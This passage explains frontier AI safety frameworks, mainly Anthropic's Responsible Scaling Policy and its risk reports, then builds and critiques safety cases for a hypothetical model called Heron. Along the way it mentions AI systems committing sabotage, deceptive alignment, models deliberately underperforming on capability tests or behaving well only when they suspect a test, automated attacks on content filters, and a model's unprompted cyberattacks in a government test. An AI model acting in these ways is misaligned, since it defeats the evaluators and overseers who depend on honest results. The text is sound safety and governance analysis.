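Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that early versions of the policy set out required protections for each level of capability, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If a model was about to reach the next level and the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

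Version 3, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current text is version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. It has four thresholds:

| A model or system that could... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
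| significantly help people with basic technical training make existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current "ASL-3" protections, such as filters, access controls and tests by attackers | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply equally strong protections to more uses, and warn policymakers about the most worrying routes | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
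| plausibly commit sabotage from a position of trust, for example inside an AI company | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Complete ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, assess the model's alignment and get outside review of its risk reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves |

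The recommendations call for arguments instead of the lists of controls in earlier versions. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models, but concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer to solve this by having third parties decide which arguments are good enough, though no third party currently has that power.

The last threshold shows how hard it is to define a capability precisely. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Double speed means two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold a year, their combined gain is ninefold a year. At double speed, it would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

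Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it added that the threshold isn't met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much, keeping overall progress on trend. It reasoned that this balance might continue. But AI could then already be doing much of the research without the company counting the threshold as crossed.

Anthropic also makes some promises that depend on competitors. If it has a model past the last threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Neither promise applies in a close race against less careful companies, which seems the most likely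 situation, although Anthropic says it might still pause.

### The roadmap

Version 3 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic describes these as goals rather than hard commitments, and grades itself on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports the results so far.

One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method for getting past its own filters that worked at least as well as its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic said in advance how it would judge success, then compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of biological weapons filters. The internal method, which was automated, beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic finished almost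 three months early.

Another goal, due on 1 October 2026, included thoroughly testing Anthropic's arguments that its models are aligned, probably by checking whether its methods could catch deliberately misaligned models. On 19 October the company reported that it had done less of this testing than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the principles it publishes for Claude, because the checks had found nothing that its other reviews missed. It marked the goal as "retired", although an outside grader might have called it partly missed. Readers can judge for themselves because the goal was specific and the explanation was candid.

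### What a risk report contains

Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each one must include:

- the catastrophic threats the company considered and how it chose them;
- evidence about the abilities and behaviour of each model covered, including test results;
- the safeguards in place and how well they work;
- the residual risk from each threat, and whether any model has crossed one of the thresholds above;
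- an overall assessment of the risk;
- whether, and why, the company believes the benefits justify the risk;
- plans for monitoring and reducing the risk;
- changes since the last report, including lapses in safeguards, decisions to use certain models internally, and missed roadmap goals.

The company may argue that its models add little to the risk because competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it does, and it judges the industry's total risk to be high, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how much the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive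 and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it.

A system card comes out with a new model and mainly describes that model's tests and safeguards. An Anthropic risk report covers all the company's public models and any internal models that add significantly to certain risks, and it has to justify the decision to continue. The report only has to be complete up to a date as much as 30 days before publication, so it can be out of date sooner than readers expect. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

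The August 2026 report disclosed a safety failure that a system card could easily have left out, because it concerned Anthropic's operations rather than a new model's abilities. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* describes how the filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms used by about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic reviewed about 133 million exchanges and found no clearly worrying misuse. But it concluded that similar undetected problems were more likely than it had thought, and raised its rating of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but non-negligible".

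Zvi Mowshowitz had doubted that the reports would be useful, but he changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) because Anthropic had disclosed so much more than it had to. In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it planned to use only internally.

### Did the change make the policy better?

Anthropic's main argument is that one company can't make the industry safe. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave staff a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause.

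The old promise was also weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, though he accepts that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding. Williams and Freund believe that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also note that the new version didn't lower any existing protections.

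But the timing of one change looks bad. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross this threshold but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3 removed the threshold. Anthropic had published a report on sabotage risks anyway, and its risk reports now cover similar ground. The public therefore still gets the analysis, but the policy no longer requires it to reach a particular standard.

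Mowshowitz makes a broader version of this complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objecting that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons, especially when a model is about to break one of them.

Williams and Freund have similar worries about self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and it must bring in outside reviewers only in narrow circumstances. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments without adding the new reports.

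Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively to the change but came to favour it on balance. Their strongest remaining criticism is that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else. Competition might lead a company to refuse to promise a pause, but the company could still commit to a minimum number of safety staff, or require the board to approve every model above a certain level of capability, without falling far behind. Williams and Freund also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should press harder for regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models, use external evaluators and disclose the results.

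### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

Stelling and colleagues assessed the 2025 versions of both companies' frameworks. OpenAI's framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical, and commits the company to halt further development at Critical if its safeguards fall short. It also has one of the few numerical thresholds in the industry, which is met if AI improves itself so quickly that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. Like Anthropic's old policy, OpenAI's framework allows the company to judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do.

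OpenAI described its security measures for High models in detail, but not those for Critical models. This matters more now that it has released the GPT-6.2 models, which it rates "critical" for cybersecurity. To judge whether the release was consistent with the framework, an outsider would need a clear statement of what the framework requires for Critical models.

Google DeepMind's framework covers more kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation. It is also more specific about security, because it links capability levels to security levels defined by the research organisation RAND and gives reasons for each pairing. It is less specific about safeguards against misuse, which it introduces with phrases like "may include". It sets no criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment, on the grounds that its misalignment thresholds are still exploratory.

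The companies also differ on what counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The state laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore follow its own framework and never assess a risk that the law covers.

### How the frameworks score

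Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas. For each criterion they gave a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". The overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere:

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
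|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

A company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median (last row). Governance has the most room for easy improvement, perhaps because companies can borrow from other industries. Analysing risk is harder, and even the best clauses combined score only 39% on it.

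No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had identified before. None set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks, and none offered proof that its safeguards would meet its own thresholds.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which comes from an earlier proposal led by one of the co-authors, Siméon Campos. The study measures what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even if it is set far too high.

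Rankings depend heavily on the method. Meta scored 21% here, just above Google DeepMind, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% because it also counted factors such as safety research. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The scores also predate version 3 of Anthropic's framework, whose score is hard to predict. It would probably lose points for turning commitments into recommendations and gain some for the risk reports.

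### A standard for the regulator

A regulator can hold a developer to its published framework without first deciding how dangerous the model is. If Heron promises in its framework to run a trial with novices before each release, and its transparency report doesn't mention one, the regulator can ask whether the trial took place. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Holding companies to their frameworks may also lead them to promise less.

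The regulator also has to establish which document to hold the company to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something like a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Its thresholds leave out cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, which the state laws include. The company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, published in December 2025. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls this framework weaker and objects that nothing in it is binding on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, California may not be able to enforce the commitments that the public knows best.

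The voluntary policy still has some legal effect, because California law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic could therefore miss a roadmap goal without breaking this rule, but it couldn't knowingly claim to have met that goal.

To check whether a company keeps its promises, a regulator could start with the ones that have deadlines. For example, Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, so under its own rule the next one is due by February 2027.

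## Building a safety case

A regulator can check whether Heron's developer kept the promises in its framework, but keeping them may not make Heron safe enough. The developer has to use a safety case to argue that it does.

### Where the method comes from

Safety cases began in British industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in nuclear power. *Regulatory reform*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, traces the idea to that year's Nuclear Installations Act. Other hazardous industries adopted safety cases after the accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976.

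The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which destroyed a large North Sea platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring the operator or owner of every offshore installation to prepare a safety case. The resulting regulations date from November 1992 and took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

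Until then, inspectors had enforced one rigid set of rules on every installation, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes. An operator could follow all the rules and still overlook a danger specific to its own platform. Under the new system, each operator had to identify the hazards on its platform, explain how it would control them, and demonstrate that it could work safely. Hudson's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* explains that operating without an HSE-approved safety case would be an offence after November 1995.

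Safety cases are attractive for AI because the developer has to argue that its model is safe but can choose the methods, so the regulator doesn't need a rulebook that keeps up with the technology. However, the three state laws and the EU's Code of Practice do not carry over the regulator's power to refuse approval, so under them a developer can release a model without a regulator accepting a safety case.

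### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. It helps to separate out a few more parts. For Heron and biological weapons, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope and setting | The version released in March 2027, which anyone with an account can use online, with its filters and monitoring switched on |
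| Top claim | In this setting, Heron poses no unacceptable risk of helping someone make a biological weapon |
| Sub-claims | Novices can't get material help through the product; nobody can steal the weights |
| Argument | A novice can use Heron only through the product or through stolen weights, so the two sub-claims together establish the top claim |
| Evidence | Results of attacks on the filters; a security review |
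| Assumption | Real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers |
| Conditions that void the case | The developer loosens the filters; someone publishes a reliable way past them |

The evidence in a safety case supports the top claim only within the stated scope. If the developer published Heron's weights, the test results would still be accurate, but they would no longer support the top claim because anyone could run the model without the filters.

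A good scope also states when the safety case stops applying. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the safety case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new safety case.

The same example defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. No test could confirm such a figure directly, because by the rule of three from the section on capability tests, it would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) prefer a claim in words, because a number would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently achieve. But a company can then interpret "unacceptable" however it wants. A reasonable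 compromise is to state a numerical target and be open about which steps towards it are guesses.

The argument is the part that developers most often leave out. Goemans and colleagues mainly use two kinds of step:

- **Decomposition** breaks a claim into smaller ones. The developer might argue that Heron poses no unacceptable risk because it poses none in biology, in cybersecurity or from loss of control. This works only if the list is complete and the separate risks are still acceptable when added together.
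- **Substitution** replaces a claim that nobody can test with a similar one that somebody can. The developer might argue that Heron can't find flaws in a power company's software because it failed a set of practice tasks. This works only if the tasks resemble the real thing.

Each step depends on an extra claim, which Goemans and colleagues call a side-claim and write next to the argument. Critics can usually do best by checking these side-claims first, because the test results that support a safety case are often solid, and the claim that they represent the real world is more likely to be the weak point.

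A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim. If a tester gets a working virus protocol from Heron, that contradicts the claim about novices. If it turns out that each tester had only two hours, the claim may still be true, but the evidence no longer supports it. The developer should list the defeaters it knows about and respond to each.

### Two ways to draw it

People usually draw a safety case as a diagram, with the top claim above and the evidence below. The two common notations are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). As a small example, we can use the requirement for Heron's safeguards from the section on safety tests, which is that no tester with an undergraduate science degree correctly answers more than five of 50 set questions within 100 hours.

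| Content | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Novices can't get material help from Heron in making a dangerous virus | Claim | Goal |
| This concerns the public product, with its safeguards on | Part of the claim's wording | Context |
| Judge the help by how well testers do on 50 set questions | Argument | Strategy |
| The questions cover the steps that novices find hardest | Side-claim | Assumption |
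| Five is a sensible limit, because people who get only five right still fail in the laboratory | Side-claim | Justification |
| No tester got more than five right in 100 hours | Sub-claim | Sub-goal |
| The test report | Evidence | Solution |

Both columns contain the same reasoning. GSN has six kinds of element and two kinds of connecting line, one for support and one for context. Rectangles represent goals, parallelograms represent strategies and circles represent solutions. The extra symbols make GSN harder to learn, but they require the writer to state the context and to separate what the company assumes from what it can justify. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read.

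British regulators and engineers use both Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The guide for inspectors from ONR, the country's nuclear regulator, has an appendix on CAE, while Feakins and colleagues cite 2014 evidence that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. An AI developer can use either, or an indented list, as long as a reader can find what supports each claim.

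### Why a model might not cause the harm

Drawing on earlier work by Joshua Clymer and others, Goemans and colleagues distinguish three reasons to believe that a model won't cause a particular harm. The model may be unable to cause it, even without safeguards. Its safeguards may prevent the harm, which they call a control argument. Or the model may be trustworthy, meaning that it consistently behaves well even though it could do otherwise.

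| Argument | Main evidence | If someone steals the weights | A common way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Capability tests with the safeguards off | Still holds | Testers didn't draw out the model's best performance |
| Safeguards | Attacks on the safeguards | Fails, because a thief can remove them | Someone finds a new attack, or a filter is off |
| Trustworthiness | Behavioural audits, training records, study of the model's internal workings | Fails if the thief retrains the model | The model behaves well only when it suspects a test |

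Inability is the simplest of the three, and in 2024 developers mostly relied on it, often without writing the argument down. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to need the other two as models became more dangerous. Clymer and colleagues also describe a fourth kind, deference, in which people rely on the judgement of AI systems they have reason to trust.

Developers also argue by comparison. For example, a developer might claim that a new model is no riskier than one already on sale, which is easier to test than whether the new model is safe. But Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who include this type of argument in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that often nobody certified the older system either. Developers could compare each of ten successive models with the one before without anyone having shown that the first was safe.

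### A complete example: hacking

The template by Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument about cyberattacks. Suppose Heron's developer fills it in for the public, online version of the model. The scores below are invented, and are for a model much weaker at hacking than the best models of late 2026.

The developer's top claim is that Heron poses no unacceptable cyber risk in this setting. The developer divides attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which don't. These two categories cover every attack by definition.

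Nobody can test Heron on attacks that nobody has thought of, so for these the template relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues note two defeaters: the harm may come faster than the company can respond, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product.

Feakins and colleagues object that this branch goes straight from claim to evidence, with no argument in between. The missing argument is presumably that novel attacks will start small, that monitoring will detect them, and that the company will switch Heron off before they become serious. The first of these assumptions looks doubtful, so the objection is about the reasoning as well as the notation.

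For conventional attacks, the developer lists threats, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The template has seven levels of attacker, from a novice with no technical skills to a wealthy state that spends up to $1 billion on an operation. At a minimum, the developer must test whether the model can help with the threats that require the least skill, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

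One such threat is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks, who uses Heron to find and exploit flaws in a power or water company's software. The developer must show that Heron can't raise this person to the next level, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

Testers can't attack a real power company, so their proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The developer uses 50 tasks on finding flaws and 50 on exploiting them. These are easy to mark, since the solver either finds the string or doesn't. But the developer must show that the tasks predict success against real infrastructure, by experiment or with the help of outside experts. Otherwise the developer could pick tasks that Heron is bad at.

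To set thresholds, the developer gives the tasks to people who have only an internet search engine. Apprentices solve an average of 20 of the finding tasks and 15 of the exploiting tasks. The developer sets the thresholds lower, at 16 and 12, because someone may later find a better way to use Heron.

A person with non-expert skills works with Heron, giving it hints and correcting its course. Together they solve nine of the finding tasks and four of the exploiting tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 10% to 31% on the finding tasks, below the limit of 32%, and 3% to 19% on the exploiting tasks, below the limit of 24%. If they had solved 12 finding tasks, their success rate would still have been under the limit, but the interval would have reached 37%, and the developer would have needed more tasks.

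**Elicitation.** The developer must also show that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's capabilities. Under the template, the effort required depends on the attacker, so a case about a data analyst needs less than one about a state. For the most demanding cases, testers keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the gains become small. They should also check whether the model is deliberately underperforming. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, but the later experiments described above make the possibility harder to dismiss.

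The finished case looks like this:

| Claim | Support | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Heron poses no unacceptable cyber risk in this setting | Claims 2 and 3 | Acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable one |
| 2. Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring, revision procedure, emergency plan | Harm comes too fast |
| 3. Conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Claim 4, similar claims about other threats, outside review of the list | A threat is missing, perhaps because governments keep it secret |
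| 4. Heron can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level against infrastructure | Claims 5, 6 and 7 | The tasks don't resemble real attacks |
| 5. A non-expert with Heron solves fewer than 16 of 50 finding tasks | Score of 9 | Errors in the test or its marking |
| 6. A non-expert with Heron solves fewer than 12 of 50 exploiting tasks | Score of 4 | Errors in the test or its marking |
| 7. The testers drew out enough of Heron's ability | Test records, fine-tuning results, independent review | Real attackers have better methods or data |

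A reader who doubts the top claim can trace it to two scores and several judgements. The judgements deserve more attention. For example, the template gives no evidence for its assumption that poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important sources of weak results.

The template also leaves out some dangers. It measures whether Heron raises an attacker's skill, so it would miss a model that let an apprentice attack a thousand companies instead of one. Goemans and colleagues leave this increase in scale for further research, along with attacks by AI systems acting on their own, which they called speculative. Such attacks are no longer speculative after Claude Mythos 5's unprompted attacks in the UK AISI test, so a cyber case written today needs to include at least one threat with no human attacker.

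### When the model passes the tests

Now suppose Heron's successor solves 41 of the finding tasks and 33 of the exploiting tasks in the same tests. Claims 5 and 6 would then be false. Claim 4 would lose its support, and so would claims 3 and 1, because a claim broken down into parts needs support for every part. The developer may still have a good argument about some other threat, such as personalised phishing emails, but that wouldn't restore support for these claims.

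The new scores don't prove that the model is dangerous, because capture-the-flag exercises may be easier than attacks on a well-defended power company. The developer could try to save the inability argument with harder tests. That would have been a sensible next step in 2024, but it is a poor one for the strongest models of 2026, which have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. The hardest tasks in the template's own finding suite already involve complex new flaws that existing tools can't find, so there is little room for harder tests.

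Raising the limits would be worse. If apprentices solve 20 tasks, raising the limit from 16 to 45 changes what the developer is claiming, because a model could bring a data analyst up to expert level and still pass.

The developer therefore has to replace claim 4. The old claim was that Heron can't give a non-expert this ability. The new one is that the successor could, but its safeguards will keep non-experts from getting it. Much of the earlier work is still useful. The list of attackers and targets stays the same, and the capability scores now indicate how much help someone would get if the safeguards failed. But the new claim needs several sub-claims that the old case could do without:

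- the filters block the dangerous requests, even when a determined attacker rewords them;
- they cover every route to the model, including other companies' apps and accounts for contractors;
- customers who get looser safeguards, such as security firms, are who they claim to be;
- the company will notice a successful attack and fix the problem before many people can use it;
- the weights are secure against the thieves that the company expects.

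The evidence for the first of these comes from attacks by outside testers, as described in the section on safety tests. The second is easy to overlook. Anthropic found that the biological weapons filters on its contractors' platforms had been off for eleven months, though the filters may have worked perfectly everywhere else. A safety case based only on tests of the public product would not have revealed the gap.

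A safety case based on safeguards also needs more upkeep than one based on the model being incapable of causing the harm. The model's weights don't change after release, so a claim of inability weakens mainly as people learn to use the model better. A claim about safeguards can suddenly become false because someone shares an attack or an engineer changes a setting. The developer should attach a date and a retesting schedule to each claim about a safeguard.

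For a model with public weights, there may be no good replacement for claim 4, because users can remove the safeguards. The developer could still argue that other freely available models are just as capable, but this argument doesn't work for the first model to reach a new level of capability.

A safety case also can't rely on the model's trustworthiness when the concern is human attackers, because a well-behaved model may still help someone who lies convincingly about being a security researcher. Trustworthiness matters more when the developer has to explain why the model won't break into systems by itself. Outside testers can measure how well a filter resists attacks, but no test measures a model's intentions as directly.

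### Arguing from the whole life of the model

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that the usual approach to AI safety cases starts too late. A developer typically trains a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing bad. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. Tests such as firing birds at the engine are only one part of the argument that it is safe.

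They also argue that the main reason for using safety cases in AI is their success in other dangerous industries. If AI developers borrow the name but leave out the methods, that record no longer supports their approach.

Their alternative is a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below this goal are two hazardous events. The model could have abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, appearing to share its developer's goals while pursuing different ones. For each event, the developer argues that it has controls in place during development, at deployment and afterwards, and cites evidence for each control.

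Applied to Heron, with controls invented for illustration, the structure might look like this:

| Stage | Help with weapons | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Remove dangerous material from the training data; train the model to refuse | Find and remove training exercises that reward cheating |
| Deployment | Test the filters; limit access to the riskiest abilities | Audit the model's behaviour; have outsiders review the results |
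| Afterwards | Track successful attacks and retest the filters | Look for deception in real use; restrict or withdraw the model if it appears |

Following the order used in safety engineering, the developer first tries to eliminate a hazard, then reduces whatever it can't eliminate, and finally records the residual risk and who accepted it. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a model learns about weapons from training data too vast to clean completely. The developer trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, so the developer then teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on ratings can also make a model flatter its users, and a named person has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

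British safety law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may stop when the cost of a further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this test helps with risks of extinction, where multiplying even a tiny probability by an effectively infinite harm would otherwise forbid everything. The test does help a company reach a decision, but if the harm is effectively infinite, hardly any cost is disproportionate, so somebody still has to judge how much safety is worth.

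The approach is most useful for deceptive alignment, where tests are weakest because a model may notice that it is being tested. For example, tests showed that Anthropic's model guessed passwords, but the company could only find and fix the cause by examining the model's training.

Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must be about outcomes, and a long list of careful steps doesn't show that the model is safe. If the York structure contained only "we filtered the data" and "we trained it to refuse", it would describe the developer's effort but not the results. Each control needs evidence of how well it worked. The York example relies on existing research for its evidence, so it is a sketch of a safety case, not a finished one for a real model.

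Part of the disagreement is about how much of the older method can transfer to AI. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. An aircraft engineer specifies what a part should do before building it, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. A company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. AI safety cases will therefore probably rely more on testing and frequent revision than those for aircraft. But developers should still explain the choices they did control, such as what went into the training data.

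The two approaches also overlap more than the criticism suggests. The cyber template includes monitoring after release and is deliberately limited to the decision to deploy. A developer could put the worked case above into the deployment row of a York-style structure and add the rest of the structure around it.

### The EU's Model Report

For companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, the nearest equivalent to a safety case is the Model Report. Commitment 7 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, sets out the contents. Under the heading "Reasons for proceeding", the developer must provide:

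- a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators or others influenced the decision.

The safety margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that underestimated its ability, and safeguards that people bypass or switch off. In the worked case, the gap between the apprentices' 20 tasks and the developer's limit of 16 is such a margin, but the developer would have to explain why four tasks are enough.

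Most parts of a safety case have a counterpart:

| Part of a safety case | In the Model Report |
|---|---|
| Scope and setting | The versions on offer, how they differ, and how people use the model or will probably use it |
| Top claim | The systemic risks are acceptable |
| Argument | The detailed justification, in any form |
| Evidence | All relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test |
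| Assumptions | Assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other systems |
| Known weaknesses | The limitations of the safeguards |
| Conditions that void the case | The foreseeable conditions under which the justification fails |

The random samples are valuable because a reader can see what the model did and doesn't have to rely on the score. The developer must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full ability. This comparison separates the inability argument from the safeguards argument, though the Code doesn't use those terms.

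The Code also comes close to requiring that a developer justify its framework as well as follow it, as Buhl and colleagues demand. A signatory must explain in its framework why its risk tiers and other criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable. It then applies those tiers and criteria to one model in the Model Report, so a reviewer needs both documents to see the whole argument.

The main thing missing from the Code's requirements is structure. The developer has to give a detailed justification, but doesn't have to break it into claims, connect each claim to its evidence or answer specific defeaters. A company could attach 200 pages of results to several paragraphs of confident prose, and an official at the AI Office would have to work out which result supports which statement. Heron's developer could avoid this by using the table of claims from its safety case as the justification and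 citing the evidence for each claim.

The AI Office also lacks the power that HSE had over oil platforms, because the Code lets developers launch a model without the office's approval. The developer must provide the report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided that the developer promptly sends an interim one. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding but doesn't have to include the full test results, so officials may have to wait three weeks for the results they need to check those reasons.

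The rules for updates are stronger. A developer must revise the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. If Heron's developer gives the model new tools that materially change what it can do, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before customers get the tools. If an outsider finds a way past the filters, the developer need only update the report "within a reasonable amount of time", and Heron can stay on the market in the meantime if the developer still judges the risk acceptable.

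## Judging whether a safety case holds

Heron's developer decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so somebody else should check its reasoning. A reviewer could work in this order:

1. Restate the main claim so that it could turn out to be false.
2. Look for threats that the developer left out.
3. Test each inference by asking whether the conclusion could be false even if every supporting claim were true.
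4. Look for defeaters, the specific reasons to doubt a claim.
5. Decide how much confidence the surviving argument deserves.

The test results come late in this order because checking them can take weeks, and good evidence for a badly stated claim is of little use.

The example below is the safety case for Heron's successor from the previous section. That model is so good at hacking that its developer can't argue that it is incapable of causing harm and has to rely on safeguards.

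### Restating the claim and finding missing threats

If a developer claims that its model "poses no unacceptable cyber risk", a reviewer could restate this as a prediction that, for the next six months, nobody without professional hacking experience will be able to use the model, through any product that runs it, to break into a power or water company. This version specifies a period, an attacker, a route and a target, and a single such break-in would prove it false. Before reading any test results, the reviewer should check whether the developer accepts this version or meant something weaker.

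Key words can also change meaning partway through a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "uplift". Suppose the top claim rules out any useful help to an attacker, but the tests only check whether the model raises someone by a whole skill level. A model that gives smaller but still useful help would pass the tests and make the top claim false.

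Reviewers can find missing threats by writing their own list before they read the developer's, then comparing the two. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for making safety cases more rigorous, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want the developer to give evidence that its own list is complete. Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist of things developers tend to overlook, such as insiders, unskilled but persistent attackers, and failures that spread from one system to another. They acknowledge that their own example counts only financial losses, so it would miss an attack that killed people but cost little.

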